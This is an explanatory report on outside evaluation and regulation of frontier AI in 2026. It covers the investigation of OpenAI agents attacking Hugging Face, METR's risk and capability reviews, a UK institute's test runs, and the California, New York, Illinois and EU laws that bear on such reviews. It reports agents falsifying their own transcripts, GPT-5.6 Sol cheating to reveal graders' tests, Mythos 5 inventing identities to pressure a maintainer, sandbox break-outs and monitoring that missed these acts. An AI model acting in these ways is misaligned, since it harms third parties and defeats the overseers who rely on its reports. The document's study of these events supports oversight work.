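Evaluators have their own standard, AEF-1, in which the AI Evaluator Forum sets minimum operating conditions. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. The standard's guideline is 20 business days. Transluce's six-week pilot meets it, even allowing for Christmas and New Year, and Apollo's four months easily exceed it. OpenAI now gives evaluators much more time than the four days it gave SecureBio. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. AEF-1 sets only a minimum, though, and it is voluntary, so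 developers can ignore it without penalty.

METR proposed more demanding conditions on 14 October, a day before Anthropic announced its arrangement. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose limits on access and any redactions. Employees are more likely to describe a problem in a private interview, where no manager is listening.

METR's separate proposal for an alignment assessment describes how an evaluator could work out the worst that a developer's agents might plausibly do. The evaluators would run their own experiments, and METR wrote that they should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. This would include training code and the company's simulation tools. Without them, an evaluator can study what a model did but may be unable to test whether changing the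 training conditions changes the behaviour.

OpenAI knew of this proposal and acknowledged, in a footnote to its November announcement, that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had outlined. Anthropic's terms had also been public for a month. The lack of an agreed standard does not explain why OpenAI chose narrower terms than either of these, though it may have had good reasons to start smaller, such as security or the work of supervising four organisations at once.

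### Whether employees will talk

In October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety employees. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. After losing their jobs, the three said they worried that OpenAI was backing away from its promise of embedded evaluators.

Boise State Public Radio reports the dismissed researchers' concern but not OpenAI's reasons for dismissing them. The concern is serious, especially from someone who had worked closely with outside investigators. But the report says they voiced it after they were dismissed, which does not establish that OpenAI dismissed them for it. A company may also have ordinary grounds for dismissing people who work on safety. On the underlying issue, OpenAI says its evaluation programme is new and will expand.

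Whatever the reasons, other employees know that the person who dealt with the summer's investigators no longer works at OpenAI, and that may make them cautious about talking to outsiders. Apollo's terms could make them more so. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That rule would discourage an employee who has noticed something the company would prefer to keep quiet. Apollo also needs to confirm with OpenAI what it has heard, and managers may be able to guess who said it because only a limited number of people are allowed to talk.

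Von Arx said conversations with employees "help you find your blind spots." In May, people close to the work saw the trouble before OpenAI's leaders understood it, which supports her view.

There is a case for some control, because an unrestricted conversation could reveal a customer's secrets or a security flaw, and a company needs to know who has received such information. Anthropic names the subjects its staff may not discuss and lets them talk about the rest, while OpenAI names the people who may talk. Under Anthropic's rule, an employee doesn't need a manager's permission to report a worry, but the rule doesn't protect anyone from losing a job afterwards. That protection would require a promise not to retaliate or a law against retaliation.

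### Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia

Google and Meta have given outsiders access to internal models, though for a limited exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from agents they use internally. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. METR stated that, beyond what the report noted, the companies had redacted no information important to METR's conclusions. The pilot took place before the summer's incidents. It suggests that four competitors could accept similar terms from the same evaluator without obvious harm to their trade secrets.

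Apollo Research's *Scheming research* also lists Meta's Muse Spark among the models Apollo has assessed. But assessing a single model is much narrower than having employee-like access, and METR's pilot covered only a month. Neither xAI nor Nvidia took part in that pilot.

Because the Accord leaves the terms of access open, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia can choose between the two existing arrangements when they hire their auditors in December. A company that wanted to disclose as little as possible could cite OpenAI's pilot as an accepted precedent. Its auditor could respond by citing METR's agreement with Anthropic as evidence that a leading developer can give up its veto over publication and still protect its most sensitive information.

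## What outside reviews have found and missed

In 2026, outside reviewers sometimes found things that developers had not. Outside researchers corrected OpenAI's first account of why its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and METR concluded that Anthropic had publicly understated how much its progress was speeding up. But outsiders usually worked with records the developer had selected. In June, METR was reassured by OpenAI's monitoring about two weeks before an attack that the monitoring failed to catch in time.

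### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the attack on Hugging Face, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company invited them back twice after they raised questions about its data. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

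The extra visits changed the result. OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts, the records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which it chose by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit it provided 1,196, chosen by searching for any agent that had used the main message board. To check how complete the records were, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to trace each to its author. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, although gaps in individual transcripts meant they could see only a little over 90% of it.

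On the last visit, the reviewers also learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was an agent's name. They had thought it was a project stage. That agent handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, so a report written after two days might have left out one of the main organisers.

The investigators' most important correction was that the agents were mainly looking for clues about the scorer, not for the test's answers, so hiding the answers better would not have removed that reason to attack.

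They also found that agents had worked on falsifying their own transcripts. In at least 96 cases, about 7% of the set, an agent had made the transcript show one command while a different one ran. All the examples they found were small tests. But their automatic search missed some cases, including one by the agent that founded the board, and they could not rule out subtler falsification. Anyone who reviews an agent by reading its transcripts faces the same problem.

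Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Three people could not read them all in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. This made the results less reliable, as one agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysing agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one episode, an attacker used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-looking description, and the summary did not say plainly that this was deceptive.

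GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. The authors noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught any. They thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, though nobody could have done the work by hand in the time available. These weaknesses make the report's impressions of how dishonest or well organised the agents were less reliable than its conclusion that they were preoccupied with the scorer, which it documents with many of their own messages.

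The investigators also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The agreement excluded the May message boards, the later takeover of part of OpenAI's own network, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident. It also excluded the question of how training had produced such behaviour, which METR had wanted a full inquiry to answer.

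OpenAI could also redact almost any non-public information. The private version of the report had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version. It also removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. The reviewers said they had noted every redaction that mattered to their conclusions. They stood by their claims, but admitted that their judgement during drafting and redaction had been affected by worry that the report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They explained the agents' conduct better than OpenAI first had, but the public still depends mainly on OpenAI to explain why its staff let the warning signs pass for six weeks.

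### Four developers in one month

METR had carried out a broader review earlier in the year, a pilot with four companies. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report* covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to models and answered questions about what the models could do, how staff used them and how the company monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what confidential information METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report.

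METR asked whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to stop. It expected this to change substantially within months.

METR published this useful warning on 19 May, a week after an OpenAI agent left the first note in the company's software store. The later events did not quite match METR's definition, since OpenAI had launched the agents itself, but the agents communicated for weeks in ways the company had not authorised. METR could not have found the message board because its review period had ended in March. It tentatively planned to do another late in the year, which would leave more than six months between reviews.

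METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the pilot the most rigorous independent assessment yet of catastrophic risks from AI development. But METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to hold companies firmly to account. Any participant could withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its confidential information, so readers cannot tell whether another company joined and then left. METR omitted some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The report is therefore informative about the industry but offers little help in identifying the least careful developer.

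### GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating

Even a reviewer with good access to a model may be unable to measure its abilities. METR usually estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. When METR (2026) tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark its work.

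The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not stated; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compared the result to a scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and more than 3,000 for the same person in boots. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Under a rule with a limit of, say, 100 hours, the same model would have passed or failed depending on how the examiner counted cheating.

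METR still judged, from the long-term trend and other test results OpenAI had given it, that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. It concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, made the stronger claim that Sol did not reach even the lower High threshold. METR's conclusion is consistent with that claim but does not confirm it.

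METR's remarks about OpenAI's monitoring look less sound in hindsight. METR praised the company's extensive monitoring of models in internal use. OpenAI had also told METR about cases in which the model cheated or concealed misbehaviour. METR found this reassuring, reasoning that a company that caught these faults would probably also catch worse ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power.

METR published this on 26 June, six weeks after OpenAI's agents began leaving each other messages. METR's reasoning was sensible for the incidents it knew about, but those incidents came from the parts of OpenAI's work that OpenAI was monitoring.

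METR wrote that future models might seem better behaved only because they had learned to evade monitoring, and that a traditional test before release could not rule this out. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR said it had not changed any conclusion at OpenAI's request, but warned readers not to mistake the evaluation for formal oversight.

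### The UK institute's 122 runs

In late July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents a security challenge on simulated computer networks, to compare a new network with an existing one. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions across 10 of the runs that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations.

In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of harm to anyone. Scientific American reported that the institute regarded this as its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

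Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but that figure does not predict how often an agent will misbehave in ordinary use. The institute had deliberately switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, given the agents open internet access and set them a hard challenge. In some runs, it had also mistakenly worded the instructions so that success appeared to require going outside the task. These conditions do not fully explain the behavior, because some agents also overstepped when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

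The runs were not independent either. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity. The percentage also depends on the mix of models the institute tested. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs combined.

The runs do show that current models can behave this way without being told to. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), a second independent tester reported more cases on the same day involving the two companies' models. The behaviour was therefore not limited to the institute's test setup.

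The institute had not monitored the test as it ran, a mistake also seen in the developers' own incidents. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but the institute noticed them only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It stopped every run within an hour of the alert and published its findings a week later. It admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. Outside testers, like developers, can put third parties at risk. The institute planned to have METR review what had happened.

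### What the companies found themselves

Anthropic's July search found three breaches in a day. An outside reviewer would have needed Anthropic's records to do the same. Developers have the clearest advantage over outside reviewers in large searches like this one.

But a developer has to think to look for breaches. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, and it missed the January breach at first. Anthropic found that breach itself, but only when its work with METR required it to gather records.

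On 18 June an OpenAI agent entered an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this 84 days later, on 10 September, and until then had no reason to check what the agent had seen or changed. The two dates do not show how much of the delay came from late detection and how much from late reporting. Better monitoring would speed up detection, while faster reporting would need a duty to tell victims promptly.

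The outside investigation at OpenAI could not have found the Medicare breach. OpenAI had set the period under review to begin on 26 June, eight days too late to include the breach, and the investigation covered only attacks on Hugging Face.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much more time for its next assignment, an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It worked there from 12 August to 29 October and published its report on 5 November. Anthropic gave it data on training and computing power, shared test results for unreleased models, and let it interview staff.

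METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed took the period from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself, mainly because staff were using models as research assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

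Access to unreleased models raised METR's estimate of the acceleration. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had put it at 1.7 times. METR used Anthropic's own index of test results and got 1.9 times, which it said was higher because it included newer models. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, since METR's 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement.

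METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic had said in the August report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's estimate compares the company's progress with its own past, so it does not directly contradict that claim.

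This was the second time METR had found fault with Anthropic's reasoning on the subject. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, although METR agreed with the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought too small and too crudely worded to be good evidence about the risk. In the autumn, Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, and METR called those answers very weak evidence. Reviewers can check a developer's arguments well without discovering a hidden incident, because they have less reason than the developer to accept a convenient one.

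However, readers cannot easily check METR's own argument, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful to its conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to verify, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because publishing a safety report could then add to the danger it describes. METR acknowledged that the public had to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

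The report also had consequences for Anthropic's safety framework. Cotra, who had not worked on the report, thought the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood relative to that threshold.

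### Time, staff and access

More staff would have made the Hugging Face investigation more reliable, since people could have checked more of what the AI agents wrote. But more staff would not have widened its scope, because the most important omissions, including OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the early warnings, came from the terms of the agreement. Time also mattered, because each return visit to OpenAI let the investigators ask for records they had not known they needed.

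Outside reviewers who find a flaw often do not get to check the fix, as happened to the UK institute with GPT-5.5 in April. METR later found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. The Insider's *Исследователи нашли в системе мониторинга OpenAI уязвимость* reports that OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its working safeguards, but that METR had not verified the fixes.

Most reviews also depend on an invitation from the developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations of particular models since 2023. METR did 12 in partnership with the developer. The three it did alone all covered publicly downloadable models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Without an invitation, outsiders can test a closed model only after its public release, so they cannot examine the unreleased versions that caused most of the summer's trouble.

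The embedded evaluators are meant to examine those models, but it is too early to judge most of their work. McCandlish said METR's November report was separate from Anthropic's embedded evaluation programme and had begun well before it. At OpenAI, Transluce's six-week evaluation runs until about mid-January 2027, and Apollo Research's four-month evaluation runs until mid-March at the earliest.

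## Who can require a review and stop a model

Most outside reviews in 2026 took place because a developer agreed to them. A law can instead give an authority up to three powers: to require a review, to see the results, and to block a model or have it withdrawn. Each power is of limited use alone. An official who can't see the results must trust the developer's summary, and even an official who can see them can only warn people unless the law also allows action against the model. By December 2026 California, New York and Illinois had all passed laws on frontier models, but none of these laws let anyone block a model. The European Commission has had all three powers since 2 August 2026, though only over models sold or offered in the European Union.

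### What each law allows

| Law | In effect | Developers covered | Who can require an outside review | Who sees the results | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Over 10²⁶ training operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Nobody | The public sees summaries; a state office gets summaries on internal use | Nobody |
| California SB 813 | Criteria for auditors due by 1 January 2028 | Any size, voluntarily | Nobody | The state sees auditors' methods, not their findings | Nobody |
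| California AB 1405 | Register of auditors due by 1 January 2029 | Any size, if audited | Nobody | The audited company | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | As in SB 53 | The law itself requires one every year | The developer, with rules on publication | Nobody |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | As in SB 53 | Nobody | The public sees summaries; a new state office oversees compliance | Nobody |
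| EU AI Act | Commission's powers date from 2 August 2026 | Strictest duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations; no minimum revenue | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission, within the EU |

The other two states modeled their laws on California's. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

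SB 53 makes the companies' voluntary frameworks enforceable, so a developer that violates its own framework can now face a penalty. But the developer still writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The law firm Akerman pointed out that neither California nor New York had a clear way to verify that developers were following their frameworks. Illinois addressed this with a law in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The audits start a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law also regulates the auditor's access and the publication of the results, according to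 a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

An Illinois auditor will check whether the developer follows its own framework, much like the task the Accord gives its auditors. If the framework does not cover the environments where the developer tests its agents, the auditor may have nothing to check there.

New York's RAISE Act requires the same kinds of frameworks and reports as California's law. According to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, it also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules. This office may be the most useful part of the law, because it could fill in details as models change without waiting for the legislature.

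California's two laws of September 2026 regulate auditors rather than developers. SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations". Engineers from competing AI companies will sit alongside safety experts on the working groups that advise the agency. The law does not require any developer to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit.

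Starting in 2029, AB 1405 will ban unregistered auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not take a job if it has a business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Accenture, which promotes Anthropic's tools while evaluating its models, might have difficulty meeting this standard. But SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law, and California does not yet require any such audit of frontier developers. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, it would not cover much of the evaluators' current work.

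The EU's AI Act goes much further. A developer whose model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents and can test the model or appoint experts to test it, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market.

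The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. Under SB 53, the same developer would risk at most $1 million per violation.

### What lobbying changed

American legislators have considered stronger powers several times. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. After winning amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, whose report led to SB 53.

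Three advocacy groups, Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored SB 53, according to the California Senate's *SB 53* (2025). One version included annual audits starting in 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. The final law does not include audits. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked him to let companies meet California's requirements by following federal or European ones. The law partly allows this, because the state may accept a federal incident-reporting rule at least as strict as its own.

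In New York, the original RAISE bill would have barred developers from releasing models they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm (MultiState, *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*). After the technology industry lobbied against the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed scaling it back (Ha, 2025, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*). She signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and they then replaced much of its text with text from California's law (MultiState, 2026, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones (IAPP, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). The final maximums are $1 million and $3 million.

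Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, chose as its first target Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the State Assembly.

SB 813 came from Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, according to the California Senate's *SB 813* (2026). Under an early version, if an approved body had certified a model, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that legislators dropped this presumption. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. That largely answers David Sacks's fear that official approval would replace liability, at least in California.

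In Europe the main dispute was over a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, which still has to obey the Act, refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty.

Lobbying does not explain every cut. A legislator could reasonably doubt in 2025 that there were enough competent auditors, and there are still only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. But every provision that would have restricted a release was cut, and those that remained mostly require companies to publish and report. The largest developers could accept these fairly easily because they already published frameworks and system cards.

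### An agent that breaks out of a test

Suppose a large Californian developer is testing an unreleased model's hacking skills. The model, running as an agent, finds a flaw in its sandbox, reaches the internet and copies data from another company's server. Nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to a few million dollars.

No American law in force in the summer of 2026 would have required an outsider to review the test beforehand. SB 53 came closest, because it requires a developer's framework to cover the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. But the developer does the review itself and sends the state only a summary. The law also does not define "internal use", so a company might argue that a test doesn't count.

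From 2028, Illinois's annual audit could catch the problem in advance if the developer's framework promised secure test environments and the auditor checked them. But it could easily miss a sandbox that staff rebuilt the month after the audit. The vetoed SB 1047 would have applied earlier, because it required developers to have a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down in place before training began.

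Whether SB 53 would require a report afterwards depends on how the agent behaved. The law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law sets the scale of a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
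- The developer loses control of a model and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

The imagined break-out meets none of the first three definitions, and it meets the fourth only if the agent also deceived its developer. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face tampered with the records of their own commands, so OpenAI might have had to report that attack within 15 days of discovering the deception. But OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether the tampering showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Google's agent stopped once it recognised the mistake, so SB 53 probably did not require Google to tell California anything.

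A victim that knows what happened can also report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services. These reports are exempt from public records requests, and from January 2027 the office will publish only anonymised totals. A company that had not noticed an attack by an agent would not learn about it from these totals.

Starting in January 2027, New York will require safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours. Its final law follows California's definitions closely, so the same sandbox break-out would probably not be covered there either. The break-out fits much better under an earlier version of the law, which, according to the National Law Review, counted a critical failure of technical or administrative controls as a safety incident.

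SB 813 and AB 1405 would have required nothing before the test or after it.

The European Commission has the strongest powers, but they are poorly suited to this case. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI never intended to sell its research model, so the Act probably would not have covered it. If a developer does plan to sell a model in Europe, it must assess risks that may arise from the model's development. The Commission can later ask to see that assessment, but by then the break-in would be over.

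SB 53 forbids AI developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing safety risks who report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger or has violated the law. This protection does not cover employees who confide in an embedded evaluator, which is a serious gap now that developers are inviting evaluators in.

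A law requiring a review before a break-out like this would have to apply when a company starts running a capable agent with tools, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

### California's suit against OpenAI

General laws cover some conduct that the AI laws do not. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He also accuses the company of misleading the public about how closely it supervised its tests. "Don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards," he said, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

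Bonta argues that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). OpenAI's own account of the warning signs it missed is useful evidence for him.

California says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than the company had disclosed publicly. In its complaint, the state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

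OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has found. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published a technical report and an independent report, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with the attorney general. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Anthropic, Meta and Google also had break-outs, but their failures are a weak defence for OpenAI. Those failures may help Bonta show that the danger was foreseeable, if OpenAI should have known about them in time. OpenAI's better argument is that punishing the company that disclosed the most might lead the others to disclose less.

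The public nuisance claim may be the harder one to win, because judges disagree about how far the law extends beyond traditional uses such as pollution and blocked roads. A California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against former makers of lead paint in 2017, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned one against an opioid manufacturer in 2021. Bonta would also have to persuade a court that break-ins at particular organisations endangered the general public.

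### The FTC inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is conducting a broader inquiry. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack.

The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents and seek orders against unfair or deceptive practices. Under its general powers, it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the president's Super Intelligence Force, whose other members serve an administration that opposes new AI regulation. The FTC could still investigate seriously, but Ferguson's second role makes the outcome harder to predict.

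### Whether lawsuits can replace prior review

Mark Zuckerberg has argued that the threat of lawsuits makes developers careful. The California case supports his argument because general law applied to an internal test that no AI statute clearly covered. If the state's account is right, its investigators also learned of incidents unknown to the public and outside researchers. A company can refuse to give a document to an evaluator who works by agreement, but it risks a court order if it defies a subpoena.

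Bonta has also asked the court to stop OpenAI from continuing the practices he objects to. A judge could in principle order better containment or supervision before OpenAI runs certain tests again, which would be something like prior review for that one company.

But the suit came four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years. By then OpenAI will have replaced the models and probably the test environments. Damages can make up for a few days of disruption at Hugging Face, but no company could pay for the kind of catastrophe that Dario Amodei describes, so lawsuits are a much weaker deterrent to catastrophes than to smaller accidents.

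A lawsuit can also make companies less willing to accept voluntary review, since an assessor's findings might be used as evidence. A legal duty to admit reviewers would reduce this problem, because a company could no longer protect itself by keeping them out.

Lawsuits and prior review would work better together. Reviewers would produce records that a court could use, and the risk of a lawsuit would give developers a reason to take the reviewers' warnings seriously.

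### Congress and the state laws

Congress could override any of the state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. Technology companies have lobbied for this, arguing mainly that 50 different sets of rules would slow American developers down. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned of a disruptive "patchwork". Andy Jung of TechFreedom, another think tank, added that pre-emption gets harder the longer Congress waits.

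The state laws that apply to frontier developers so far differ little. The three laws share their main definitions, thresholds and structure, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will meet both New York's normal deadline and California's. The argument against a patchwork of state laws is stronger for companies that must also follow state laws on hiring, privacy and deepfakes.

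In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a broad proposal to pre-empt state AI laws. That December President Trump signed an executive order that threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband funding if their AI laws were too burdensome. By June 2026 his effort to override those laws had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

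Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI. In exchange, licensed independent auditors would have examined every large developer twice a year, with full access to its records, staff and systems. The bill would also have given CAISI, the federal testing centre, a legal basis and $300 million over three years.

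The draft's audit requirements were stricter than those in any state law. A developer that did not comply could have faced a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. But the requirements would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

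Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, had proposed a milder form of pre-emption in March that would override state law only where it conflicted with her bill. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* (2026) describes the audits in her draft as checks for political bias in high-risk AI systems. The audits would not examine how a developer contains its agents.

The November elections changed the prospects for all of these bills. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan is now reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, and may proceed without Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require more incident reports, and audits where AI systems help build their successors. In November, Amodei asked for a similar federal minimum.

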